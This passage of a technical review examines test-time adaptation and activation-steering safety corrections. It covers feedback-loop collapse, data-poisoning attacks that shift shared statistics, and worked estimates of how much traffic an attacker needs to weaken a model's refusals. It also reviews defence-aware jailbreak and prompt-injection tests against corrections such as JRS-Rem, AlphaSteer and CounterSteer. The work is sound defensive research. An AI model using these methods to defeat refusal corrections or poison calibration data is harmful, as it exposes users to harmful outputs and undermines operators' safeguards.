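In the filter example, resetting the threshold to 1.5 after every third round would keep the average miss rate at about 16%. The resets lose no useful adaptation there because conditions haven't changed. When conditions have changed, a full reset erases useful adaptation along with the errors.

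In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) try to reduce that drawback. Their method measures how strongly the predictions in each batch concentrate on a few classes, and resets part of the model when this concentration rises above its running average. It restores the layers nearest the output, where errors tend to appear first, and includes more layers when the rise is larger. An extra term in the training objective pulls important weights back towards values learned earlier in the stream.

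The table shows accuracy for ROID with resets added. ROID already mixes some of the original weights back in at every step. The columns come from different streams, so only figures within a column are comparable.

| Resets added to ROID | Easy long stream | Hard long stream | Hard stream, irregular changes | Four corruptions, 20th visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 12.5% | 16.5% | 38.0% |
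| Full, every 1,000 batches | 49.7% | 15.4% | 16.0% | 35.8% |
| Adaptive and partial | 51.4% | 22.2% | 21.6% | 43.0% |

Periodic resets helped on the hard stream but slightly reduced accuracy in the other three columns. The loss was largest when the same four corruptions kept returning, because each reset erased what the model had learned about them. The adaptive version did best throughout. Its largest gains were on the kind of stream the researchers had used to choose its settings, though they used only a small, separate portion of that data.

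*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) also resets the model when it detects drift, and reports gains of 2 to 3 percentage points over RDumb in nine runs of a million images each.

Collapse would be harder to detect from concentrated predictions in a safety filter. A classifier with 1,000 classes should rarely give the same answer to most of a batch, but a filter with two possible verdicts does this all the time because most users send harmless requests. Lim and colleagues compare each batch with a running average of recent ones, which accounts for a steady imbalance. But if the filter drifts slowly, as in the illustration, the average drifts with it and the comparison may never trigger a reset.

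### Keeping the teacher fixed

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that methods like CoTTA fail because the teacher learns from the student:

new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student

With the usual β of 0.999, the original model's direct share of the teacher falls to 37% after 1,000 batches and to less than 1% after 5,000. A stream of 7.5 million images makes more than 100,000 batches of 64. The student's errors enter the teacher and make its labels worse, and the student then learns from those labels.

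This formula doesn't prove that the teacher must get worse, because the student also started from the original weights and may have learned something useful. The experiments are more convincing. The researchers ran CoTTA's training objective on ImageNet-C without its other safeguards. After one pass, accuracy was 27.3% with the usual teacher and 28.8% with a fixed teacher, whose weights never changed. Over 20 passes, average accuracy was 7.9% with the usual teacher and 31.3% with the fixed one, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model.

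They then tested four complete methods on five long streams with two batch sizes. With the usual teacher, accuracy ended at least one percentage point below the unadapted model's in 21 of the 40 cases. With a fixed teacher, this happened in three.

Fixing the teacher can lower accuracy. Over 20 passes of ImageNet-C with batches of 64, CoTTA reached 52.8% in its normal version and 35.4% with a fixed teacher. A fixed teacher can't improve, which limits how far the student can move from the original model. But with batches of 10, the normal version reached only 3.8%, while the version with the fixed teacher reached 27.6%. RDumb had the highest average of any method in the tests with batches of 64, at 53.3%, so a fixed teacher is not clearly better than periodic resets.

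With a fixed teacher, the original filter in the example, whose threshold is 1.5, would keep providing the labels. The updated threshold would rise to 1.69 and stay there. The filter would miss 17.4% of harmful requests instead of 20.7%, because its errors would no longer produce further errors, but the original mistakes would remain.

### Why did Tent survive 256 batches?

Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran Tent on their 256-batch stream of CIFAR-10-C and found no sign of collapse. Tent's accuracy on noisy pictures rose from 74.37% when they first appeared to 76.37% when they returned. Sójka and colleagues ran Tent on the same benchmark and measured an average accuracy of 20.1%, far below the unadapted model's 56.5%.

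The starting models were probably the same or very similar, since the unadapted accuracy at the highest corruption strength was 56.5% in both papers. The most obvious difference is length. Twenty passes through all 15 corruptions contain 3 million pictures, or about 47,000 batches of 64, which is more than 180 times as many updates as in the shorter test. The shorter stream also used six types of corruption instead of 15, and the two groups may have used different learning rates or batch sizes. An experiment that varied only the length would show how much length matters.

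The results suggest that Tent can help for hundreds of batches and still fail over tens of thousands. EATA was also stable in the shorter test, but it had few errors to accumulate because it rejected so many predictions that it learned very little. Its accuracy across the 75 test conditions differed from that of re-estimated batch statistics by only 0.09 percentage points on average.

Whether a model collapses depends on more than the length of the stream. Hoang and colleagues repeated CIFAR-10-C 20 times and found that RoTTA, another method with a teacher, ended up less accurate than the unadapted model. With the same number of repetitions, Sójka and colleagues found that RoTTA averaged 82.3% accuracy. The results probably differ because Hoang and colleagues' stream placed pictures of the same class close together, so each batch was unrepresentative of the data as a whole.

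### Which safety corrections have a feedback loop?

A correction can accumulate errors in this way only if it remembers earlier requests and also learns from its own outputs.

| Type of correction | Remembers earlier requests? | Learns from its own outputs? | Main long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen direction or mean | No | No | Becomes outdated |
| Per-request shift | No | No | Fails on individual requests |
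| Running mean of uncorrected activations | Yes | No | Follows changes in the mix of requests |
| Filter or model trained on its own verdicts | Yes | Yes | Accumulates errors |

CMRM, ShiftDC and JRS-Rem belong in the first two rows, so none of them can collapse the way Tent does. But their stored directions can become outdated if users start sending new kinds of images or the operator updates the model.

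Replacing an outdated direction can create a feedback loop if the corrected model selects the new calibration data. Wei and colleagues used outside checks to label the calibration requests for JRS-Rem. Suppose an operator instead let the corrected model pick out the harmful requests in recent traffic and recomputed the direction from them. The new calibration set would omit any harmful requests the model failed to recognise, and the next direction might handle those requests even less well.

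A running mean can also create a feedback loop by accident, if the software measures activations after the correction. Suppose images shift the mean from 0 to −3. A running mean of uncorrected activations settles at −3, and subtracting it restores the mean to 0. If the software averages the corrected activations instead, the estimate shrinks as the correction takes effect. This loop is stable, unlike Tent's, but the estimate settles at −1.5, so half of the shift is never corrected.

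### Language models that train on each prompt

Most of the evidence on collapse comes from image classifiers. *CTTA-T* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptation on text, using sequences of changing topics and languages in tasks such as question answering and sentiment analysis. All the existing methods it compared got worse in this setting. The tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether a chat model would also become less willing to refuse.

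*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) examined refusals directly. In test-time training, a language model takes a few training steps to predict the words of the user's prompt, then writes its answer. The researchers applied this to 50 harmful requests, sampled ten replies to each, and counted the attack as successful if a judge model classified any of the ten as harmful.

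The prompts contained no tricks or harmful answers to learn from, but the average attack success rate across the models still rose from 4% to 17% when training changed only small add-on matrices. When training changed all the weights, the rate for Llama3 8B rose from 2% to as much as 24%. The two largest models hardly changed. Llama3 70B went from 4% to at most 8%, a difference of two requests, and Qwen3 32B stayed at about 2%. The researchers had not tuned the training settings separately for these two models, so the models may be less robust than they appear.

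The model returns to its original weights after each answer, so errors did not accumulate across requests in this experiment. More training on the same prompt did not always do more damage. Qwen3 8B's ASR was 16% after one step and 2% after five. The result does show that training on ordinary user text can weaken refusals even when nobody is trying to teach the model anything harmful. The damage might build up if a service kept the changes from one request to the next, but this experiment did not test that.

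Xu, Chen and Yin (2026), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, offer a way to see why such training is risky. For a small step,

change in the answer's log-probability ≈ learning rate × (prompt gradient · answer gradient)

The gradients are the directions to move the weights to make the prompt or the answer more likely. Training on the prompt helps only if the two directions broadly agree. The right answer to a harmful request is a refusal, and there is no obvious reason why learning to predict the request should make a refusal more likely.

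Xu and colleagues also found that a fixed learning rate can make the model worse within a single prompt. They train a small network to choose a separate rate for each layer and step, and they discard the changes to the model after each answer. This keeps one user's prompt from affecting the next, but the model has to adapt from scratch each time.

Test-time training also makes safety harder to measure. A model that trains too long on one prompt can start to produce nonsense, which the judge sometimes scored as harmful. Antonelli and colleagues found that these errors overstated ASR by up to 13 percentage points, so they check whether each reply is usable and count unusable ones as safe. A broken model can then look safe, as CMRM's may have in the retest, so tests of corrections that learn during use should report the share of unusable replies separately.

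### SafeCoEvo: learning from outside feedback

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a safety system can learn during use without relying only on its own verdicts. The system is designed for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. It leaves the agent's model unchanged and updates two safeguards around it. One is a set of written instructions, memories and permission rules, which the system revises after every task. The other is a guard, a separate model that judges whether each step is safe. The researchers trained the guard on the experience from the first 512 tasks and then used it for the next 512.

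Across all 1,024 tasks, 28.42% ended in an unsafe outcome when both safeguards stayed fixed. Updating the written rules reduced this to 17.97%, and training the guard as well reduced it to 14.01%. The share of tasks the agent completed successfully rose from 43.75% to 76.08%, so the system did not become safer just by blocking more actions.

The guard's main protection against its own errors is that its feedback comes from the benchmark, which reports after each task whether the outcome was actually unsafe. If the guard approved a dangerous step, the next update treats the approval as a mistake, whereas the filter in the illustration would count the step as another example of safe behaviour.

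Several other precautions limit the damage from a bad update. The training penalises the guard for blocking safe steps as well as for missing unsafe ones, limits the size of each change, and pulls the guard back towards its initial version. The researchers also tested successive versions on 200 separate tasks and kept the best one. Unsafe outcomes on those tasks fell from 18.50% to 6.57% by the thirteenth round of training and then rose again. The training loss stayed low, so it would not have revealed this rise on its own.

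Even with these precautions, learning did not help everywhere. Unsafe outcomes fell from 20% with fixed safeguards to 0% on 200 new tasks involving deliberate attacks, but rose from 17% to 23% on 100 new tasks about other safety risks. Training the guard on all 1,024 tasks only brought the 23% back down to 17%. The six-task difference is small, but it suggests that lessons from one kind of risk can be unhelpful for another.

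Operators rarely have a benchmark that identifies unsafe outcomes. They would need human reviewers, incident reports or another independent source, and these would cover only some requests. Partial feedback can still help. In the filter example, correct labels for every request would keep the threshold at 1.5. If reviewers checked a random half of the requests that the filter let through, and corrected the labels before each update, the threshold would settle at about 1.62. The filter would miss about 15% of harmful requests, compared with 21% without review.

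## Can an attacker shift the statistics a correction relies on?

A shared mean can drift when users change what they send, and an attacker can cause the same drift deliberately by sending inputs chosen to move the mean. Researchers have studied such attacks on test-time adaptation since 2023, under the name test-time data poisoning. The victim is usually another user, whose image the attacker does not alter.

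### How one user's inputs affect another's result

Re-estimated batch-normalisation statistics come from the whole batch, so each picture affects the result for all the others. In the earlier fog example, a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so an activation of 3 became 1, which is above average. Suppose an attacker supplies 5% of the batch, and these pictures all produce an activation of 22, which is 20 standard deviations above the honest mean. Then

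change in the mean = attacker's share × distance = 0.05 × 20 = 1 standard deviation

The mean rises to 3, so a benign activation of 3 becomes 0, which is average. The standard deviation changes even more, from 1 to about 4.5, because the variance averages squared distances. This shrinks the differences between benign pictures to less than a quarter of their proper size.

A running mean slows the attacker down. With FOA's weight of 0.1, an attacker who fills ten batches in a row moves the running mean 65% of the way to the mean of those inputs. An attacker who controls only 5% of each batch would move it by 0.65 standard deviations over the same ten batches, instead of 1. But 35% of the shift remains after ten clean batches. The basic version of NEO weights all batches equally, so timing matters more. Ten controlled batches make up half of the mean after 20 batches, but only 1% after 1,000.

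Methods such as Tent offer the attacker another route, because malicious inputs also influence the training updates, which stay in the weights.

### The Distribution Invading Attack

The founding study, *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), presents the Distribution Invading Attack, which places a small number of malicious pictures in a batch of 200. In each trial, the researchers picked one benign picture and a random wrong label, and counted the attack as successful if the adapted model gave the picture that label.

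They assumed a powerful attacker with white-box access to the model as it stood just before the batch arrived. The attacker could also see the benign images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. The attacker did not need to know which adaptation method the operator used, because the attack exploited only the re-estimated statistics.

The table shows the range of success rates across six adaptation methods, including Tent and re-estimated statistics alone.

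| Malicious share of the batch | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Not reported | Not reported | 57.9–80.8% |
| 5% | 23.2–25.9% | 26.1–46.8% | 92.8–99.5% |
| 10% | 45.7–55.5% | 71.6–93.7% | 100% |
| 20% | 82.9–92.8% | 99.9–100% | Not reported |

The often-quoted success rate of over 92% when the attacker controls 5% of the batch applies only to ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, the attacker needed about 20% of the batch for similar success. Wu and colleagues used a deeper network for ImageNet-C, and they suspect that networks with more normalisation layers are easier to attack, which may explain part of the gap. ImageNet-C's larger images also give an attacker more pixels to alter.

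Further training offered little protection. At a 5% share on ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time against methods that only re-estimate statistics, and at least 92.8% of the time against methods that also train the model.

The researchers also tried to raise the error rate on honest pictures in general. With 10% malicious pictures, the error rate of a model using re-estimated statistics rose from 47.8% to 79.0% on honest ImageNet-C pictures. On CIFAR-10-C, they tried to change one prediction without disturbing the rest. The attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time, while accuracy on the other honest pictures fell by only about 2%, so an operator who watched overall accuracy might have missed it.

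Inspecting the pictures might not help either, because the attack reached a success rate of nearly 100% on ImageNet-C with 32 malicious pictures (16% of the batch) whose alterations were almost invisible.

### Attackers with less access

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that these assumptions exaggerate the danger. A customer of a cloud service can't normally see other customers' pictures or the model's current weights, which change as the service runs. Su and colleagues therefore tested a "grey-box" attacker, who knows the model's original weights, perhaps because they are public, but sees only their own inputs and the service's replies.

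The table shows error rates on benign images when malicious inputs are spread evenly through the stream. For each method, it gives the result of the most damaging attack tested.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attacked | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8% | Not applicable | 82.1% | Not applicable |
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 78.0% |
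| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% | 61.3% | 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 53.4% | 59.9% |

Under attack on CIFAR-10-C, Tent became much less accurate than a model with no adaptation. CoTTA and ROID lost only two or three percentage points. On ImageNet-C, every method in the table still did better under attack than the unadapted model, so an operator would have been right to keep adapting.

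A version of the Distribution Invading Attack without its privileged access raised the average error rate of seven adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C only from 18.3% to 20.1%. Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more robust than earlier studies suggested. However, they measured overall error, while the most alarming results from 2023 were for attacks on a single chosen image.

A targeted attack can also succeed without that access. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) tested a grey-box attacker who wants the model to misclassify only pictures that carry a particular mark. The mark could be a sticker on a real object or a pattern in online content that the victim's software processes. The attacker never sees the victim's pictures and doesn't know the adaptation method.

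When the attacker controlled half of each batch, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to 79% to 96% of marked pictures from CIFAR-10-C and 88% to 97% of those from ImageNet-C, depending on the method and the mark. Without the attack, it gave marked pictures that label less than 4% of the time. The mix of labels in its other predictions barely changed, so counting how often the model gives each label would not expose the attack.

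An attacker would find it hard to control half of a batch on a busy service. Average success fell to about 60% when the attacker's share varied randomly between 10% and 50%, and to about 38% when the share was usually near 10%. Even 38% could be serious if the marked picture is a road sign, but both figures are far below the 2023 result of over 92% with 5% of the batch.

*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no labelled images and is nearly as effective as the strongest existing attacks. The paper also reports that existing defences were "almost ineffective".

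*R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) goes further and assumes a black-box attacker, who knows nothing about the model. The attacker sends unaltered pictures, chosen using the service's earlier answers. In a simulation based on the paper's two-class model of collapse, this made nearly all predictions the same. The collapse occurred only if adaptation also trained the model on randomly altered copies of the inputs, a common technique meant to make learning more reliable. The researchers point out that a user could trigger the same failure by accident.

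### Replacing the mean with a median

One remedy is to use a statistic that a few extreme values can't move far. In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replace the batch mean in each normalisation layer with the median. They prove that one malicious value can move the mean any distance, while the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as the attacker controls less than half of the batch.

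The improvement was large, even against an attacker who knew about the defence and could see the whole batch. With 10% malicious pictures on ImageNet-C, targeted attacks on re-estimated statistics succeeded 97.78% of the time with the mean and 0.36% with the median. The cost was a higher error rate when nobody was attacking, 69.55% instead of 66.62%. On CIFAR-10-C, the error rate rose only from 14.92% to 15.19%, but the protection was weaker:

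| Malicious share of the batch | Success with the mean | Success with the median |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.6% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 42.0% | 10.3% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 96.7% | 26.8% |
| 40% | 99.5% | 38.3% |

MedBN still calculates the spread as an average of squared distances, so extreme values can inflate it. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which gave a strong defence but substantially reduced accuracy.

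Nguyen and Nguyen's attack still succeeded 72% to 84% of the time against MedBN on CIFAR-10-C. They suggest that their attacker avoids the difficulty of working with medians by preparing the images on an ordinary copy of the model, and that the resulting shift carries over to MedBN. Another likely reason is that the attacker controlled half of the batch, which is exactly where the median's guarantee ends. Testing the attack against MedBN with a 10% share would show how much each explanation contributes.

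A median also protects less well when an activation contains many numbers. Suppose honest values follow a bell curve and the attacker controls 5% of the inputs. The attacker can push the median at most to the value that exceeds 52.6% of the honest ones (0.5/0.95), about 0.07 standard deviations from the centre. More extreme inputs don't move it any further.

But this limit applies to each number separately. LLaVA-1.5-7B's activations have 4,096 numbers, and if the attacker could move every median by 0.066, the total shift would have a length of

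0.066 × √4,096 ≈ 4.2

If the numbers vary independently, honest requests have a standard deviation of 1 along any single direction, so a shift of 4.2 along the refusal direction would be very large. The 4.2 figure is the worst case, in which the refusal direction is spread evenly over all 4,096 numbers and the attacker finds inputs that push each one the right way. The limit is 0.07 for a direction that depends on one number and about 3.4 for a typical random direction. It is unknown whether real inputs can come close to these limits. An operator who adopts medians for a language model should therefore measure the shift along the refusal direction as well as in each number.

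### Other remedies and their costs

Mixing in the stored training statistics, the safeguard for small batches, also helps against this attack because test inputs cannot change the stored values. Wu and colleagues recommend a setting that, by their formula, gives the training mean 60% of the weight, although the paper's text reverses the two ends of the scale. With this setting, an attack that moves the batch mean by 1 standard deviation moves the mixed mean by 0.4. The mixture also corrects only 40% of the real shift, but accuracy on ImageNet-C began to fall only when the training mean had more than 60% of the weight.

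They also replaced the original model with an adversarially trained one, meaning a model trained on deliberately altered pictures. Against eight malicious pictures in a batch of 200, this cut the attack's success on ImageNet-C by about 80%. The protection weakened as the attacker's share grew, and 32 malicious pictures still succeeded more than 70% of the time. When they also put 60% of the weight on the training statistics, the success rate for 20 malicious pictures fell to about 20%. An operator has to obtain or train such a model before deployment, so this remedy is harder to add to an existing service than a median.

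A running mean of the statistics helped against brief attacks. Park and colleagues tested one that starts from the training statistics and gives each new batch a weight of 0.2. When the attacker controlled 10% of a single ImageNet-C batch, the running mean reduced targeted success from 97.8% to 11.0%. In a longer test on CIFAR-10-C, the attacker put malicious images in every batch. General damage accumulated, and the error rate reached 28.8%, compared with 21.7% when only one batch was attacked. Targeted success didn't rise, but the attacker had a new target in every batch. An attacker with one fixed target could use the earlier batches to prepare, but this test did not measure that.

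Su and colleagues measured several safeguards for methods that train the model, using CIFAR-10-C. Their strongest attack on basic confidence training used inputs that leave the model uncertain, and it raised the error rate to 73.9%. Ignoring uncertain predictions reduced the error rate to 35.9%. Also training on randomly altered copies of the inputs reduced it to 20.1%, and adding a slow average of the weights reduced it to 19.8%.

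Later attacks weaken the case for each of these safeguards. The inputs in Nguyen and Nguyen's attack make the model more confident than ordinary inputs do, so a filter that removes uncertain predictions lets them through. CoTTA's slow averaging limited the attack to about 13% at first, but a simple change to the attack raised this to 41%. The random alterations are the same step that made collapse possible in Hoang and colleagues' simulation. A safeguard that works against one attack may therefore do nothing against another, or even help it.

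Keeping separate statistics for each user would prevent an attacker's inputs from affecting the correction applied to other users. This is an inference from how the attacks work, as none of these studies tested it. However, each user's estimate would be based on fewer inputs. NEO gained most of its accuracy from the first 64 pictures, and an occasional user might never send that many.

The statistics would also have to stay separate. In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) studied a system in which each device adapts the model to its own inputs and a server combines the updates into a shared model. An attacker on one device can't see the data on others, but compromised devices still substantially reduced performance across the system.

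### Which safety corrections can other users poison?

Wu and colleagues exempt adaptation methods that treat each input alone, because one user's input can't affect another's prediction. The same reasoning covers ShiftDC, JRS-Rem and the per-request version of CMRM, as well as frozen corrections once the operator has computed them. Processing several users' requests together shouldn't change this, since the language model normalises each token separately.

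A safety correction with a shared running mean would lose this protection. The attacks described so far targeted image models, so the consequences for a chat model are an inference. The earlier illustration gives a sense of scale. There, a shared mean that works correctly moves harmful requests from 1 back to 4, and the model refuses anything above 2. To get harmful requests answered, an attacker has to raise the mean by 2, so

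distance needed = 2 / attacker's share

An attacker who sends 5% of the requests would need activations 40 units from the mean, ten times the gap between harmful and harmless requests. With 20% of the requests, the required distance would fall to 10 units, and with 50%, to 4. An operator could cap the distance counted for any one activation. A cap of 10 units would limit an attacker with 5% of the traffic to shifting the mean by 0.5, but an attacker with 20% could still shift it by 2, which is just enough to succeed. An attacker could also push the mean the other way to make the model refuse other people's harmless requests.

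Blending in a stored mean could make the attack easier in this example. With 60% of the weight on the reference, the correction adds 1.2 instead of 3, and harmful requests end up at 2.2, only 0.2 above the threshold. Each malicious request now has less influence, but the attacker also needs to cause a much smaller error. An attacker who controls 5% of the requests needs a distance of 10, compared with 40 without blending. Image classifiers could tolerate a weaker correction in Wu and colleagues' tests, but a safety correction may need most of its strength to restore the refusal.

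Separate means for each user have a similar drawback. In the attacks on image classifiers, the attacker wants to change someone else's result, but on a chat service the attacker is often the person asking for harmful content. A personal mean gives that person full control of the statistic applied to their own requests. In the illustration, where 10% of the reference requests are harmful, a user would start to get answers to harmful requests if more than 60% of their own requests were harmful. This would need no special skill, because a persistent abuser sends mostly harmful requests anyway.

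Per-request corrections also give the requester some control, because the requester supplies the material for the reference, such as the picture that ShiftDC captions. A misleading picture could therefore weaken the correction. If a user asks a model to explain an image from a website, whoever put the image there could influence the correction for that request without sending anything to the service. This too is an inference from how ShiftDC works.

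### Tampered calibration data

Frozen corrections depend on the data used to compute them. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) showed that small changes to shared example texts can produce a steering vector that still works as advertised but also weakens a model's refusals. The same risk plausibly applies to safety directions, since operators compute many of them from example texts in much the same way.

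An operator who computes dataset-level CMRM from recent user requests would open this route to any user. The method's use of principal component analysis could make it especially sensitive, because the analysis looks for the direction with the largest average squared value. Suppose images shift honest requests by 3 units in one direction, while an attacker supplies 5% of the requests and shifts them by 20 units in a perpendicular direction. The two groups would contribute as follows:

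| Method | Honest requests | Attacker's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 | 0.05 × 20 = 1 |
| Average of squares | 0.95 × 3² = 8.55 | 0.05 × 20² = 20 |

A simple average would still be only about 19 degrees off the honest direction. Principal component analysis would return the attacker's direction instead, and the correction would then use that direction for every user until the operator recomputed it. Removing extreme differences before the analysis would stop the attack in this example, but not an attacker who controls more of the data and stays within the normal range.

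## Do corrections hold against attackers who know them?

An attacker who cannot tamper with the data behind a correction can still design a request that gets past it. In the few published tests, attackers who knew the correction usually failed. But most of those tests show signs that the attack was weak, so the low success rates are weaker evidence that the corrections hold than they seem.

### Why old attacks say little

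Researchers often test a new defence with existing attacks, which were tuned to models without the defence. A low success rate may therefore only mean that the defence disrupts this tuning. An attacker who knows about the defence can retune the attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences for language models, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers fitted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of the 12. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads, the rate was 2% on a fixed set of attacks and 96% when the researchers searched for new ones.

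None of the 12 defences corrects activations the way CMRM or JRS-Rem does. The closest is Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to divert its activations when they start to lead to harmful output. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B with Circuit Breakers resisted 84% of the prompts from seven existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past Circuit Breakers on every HarmBench request they tried. The two tests used different requests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

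Old attacks can also be too weak to test a correction. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a correction that protects AI agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text the agent reads. Russinovich replayed 2,052 attempts based on texts that had succeeded in a public hacking contest. None succeeded against an agent with CounterSteer, but only 128 succeeded against the same agent without it, so the other 94% could not have shown whether the correction worked.

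### What a sound test requires

For a sound test, an attacker who knows the defence must also use that knowledge, by attacking the model with the defence switched on. Croce and colleagues retested nine defences for image classifiers. One of these defences adds offsets to the classifier's activations, much as a safety correction does. Its developers reported 50% accuracy on attacked images. When Croce and colleagues reconstructed it, accuracy was 34.5% on images prepared for the unprotected classifier and 5.6% when the attack took the offsets into account.

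An attack can succeed while the correction is still active. The developers overlooked this when they argued that an attacker who knew the correction would have to push the offsets to zero, which they considered infeasible. Similarly, an attacker facing a safety correction only needs the model to answer, whether or not the correction was triggered.

Testing a defence also requires a long and varied enough search for attacks. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources, and argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day. Even a well-resourced automated search can miss attacks that people find. On a selection of their test cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a contest collectively succeeded every time.

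Testers can also check the result by comparing it with that of an attack made without knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knows the defence can always reuse that attack, so the defence-aware attack should do at least as well. If it does worse, the search missed a stronger attack that the testers already had. Croce and colleagues recommend this check because two of the papers they examined had reported defence-aware attacks doing worse than unaware ones.

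Two further checks take little effort. One is to run the same search on a model with no defence, where it should succeed nearly every time. The other is to have a person read the replies that count as successes. Nasr and colleagues verified all of theirs by hand, because an attack can work on the judge model as well as the model under test.

### Short searches against JRS-Rem and AlphaSteer

Wei and colleagues tested JRS-Rem, which removes the jailbreak-related part of an image's shift when its ratio to the whole shift exceeds a threshold. They gave the attacker full access to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the stored directions, the threshold and the removal rule. The attacker could replace the top quarter of every image with one shared pattern, optimized over 3,000 steps on 100 harmful requests from HADES. The researchers measured success on the same requests, which favours the attacker because the pattern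 doesn't have to work on new ones.

A pattern made for the unprotected model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 79% without JRS-Rem and 12% with it. The defence-aware attack had an ASR of 14%, 6% and 12% at three settings.

A real attacker would use the best setting, so 14% is the figure that matters. It is not clearly higher than 12%, since a measured rate of 12% on 100 requests is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 20%. The 6% result suggests weak optimisation at least as much as a strong defence, because 3,000 steps at that setting, with full knowledge of the defence, produced a pattern half as successful as one made without that knowledge.

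JRS-Rem's main results also suggest that the patterns added nothing, with or without the correction. With the original images, the ASR on HADES was already 84.9% without JRS-Rem and 12.4% with it. The patterns may have covered part of the harmful picture. JRS-Rem withstood this attack, but because the attack did no better than the original images, the result is weak evidence of how JRS-Rem would perform against a stronger one.

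AlphaSteer is a correction for text-only models. It adds a vector that pushes activations towards refusal, but it computes this vector from the activation itself:

corrected activation = activation + strength × (matrix × activation)

Sheng and colleagues choose the matrix so that multiplying it by the activation of a harmless request gives approximately zero, which leaves the request unchanged. Multiplying it by the activation of a malicious request should give approximately the refusal vector, which is the average difference between the activations of refused and answered requests.

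The first condition is a null-space constraint, as in NullSteer. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the first is always 0 for harmless requests, as in (0, 4) or (0, 1). A matrix that depends only on the first number will not change these activations. If a typical malicious request is at (2, 3), the researchers can scale the matrix so that a first number of 2 produces the full refusal vector. A malicious request at (0.2, 3) would then receive only a tenth of that vector.

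Real activations rarely have a number that is exactly zero for every harmless request. Sheng and colleagues therefore collect activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts, find the 60% of directions in which these activations are smallest, and treat those directions as empty. The method needs enough examples to work well. With only 3,000 harmless prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on four tests of harmless requests fell from 67.3% to 52.9%.

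They tested AlphaSteer against GCG, a standard automated attack, giving it full access to the model and the steering method and running it for 200 steps. The table compares the share of attacks the model resisted in this test with the share in their earlier test, which used ready-made GCG prompts.

| Llama-3.1-8B with | Ready-made GCG prompts | Defence-aware GCG, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58% | 57.5% |
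| One fixed refusal vector | 100% | 79.5% |
| AlphaSteer | 97% | 95.5% |

The fixed vector looked perfect against the ready-made prompts but lost about 20 percentage points when attackers took it into account, while AlphaSteer lost less than two. AlphaSteer also disrupted normal use far less. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound risky, the model answered 91.2% with AlphaSteer and 4% with the fixed vector, compared with 92.4% without steering.

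So AlphaSteer was harder to attack than a fixed vector in this test. The test gives little evidence of how hard it is to attack in general, because the search failed on 57.5% of requests even with no defence. Nasr and colleagues describe 500 steps as GCG's usual length and regard attacks of this type as unreliable against language models.

### CounterSteer and attackers with increasing access

Russinovich's test of CounterSteer is the most thorough of these because it used a graded series of attackers. CounterSteer is a frozen correction that subtracts a fixed vector from the activations of every token an agent receives from a tool, such as the text of an email. The vector comes from pairs of cases that differ in whether the model followed an embedded instruction. The aim is to stop the model from treating retrieved text as a command, not to restore refusals, but the arithmetic is similar.

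The table shows the main results for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

| What the attacker has | Successes without CounterSteer | Successes with CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Old contest texts, replayed unchanged | 128 of 2,052 | 0 of 2,052 |
| The agent's replies to 24 wordings per case | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Six rounds of automatic rewriting against the live agent | 67.3% | 17.5% |
| A vector rebuilt with the published method | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
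| The exact vector and its strength | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |

All 13 successes against wording searches involved parameter manipulation, in which the agent makes the call its user wanted but with a value supplied by the attacker, such as the wrong account number. When the attacker wanted the agent to make a different call, the same kind of search succeeded in only 3 of 18 cases.

Russinovich traced the difference to where the model makes its decision. Simple classifiers could predict well whether the model would adopt the attacker's value from its activations while it was writing that value, but did little better than chance from its activations at the hidden instruction. CounterSteer changes only the retrieved text, so it probably acts in the wrong place for these attacks. Also steering the model while it wrote helped little, and the search still succeeded in 11 of 18 cases.

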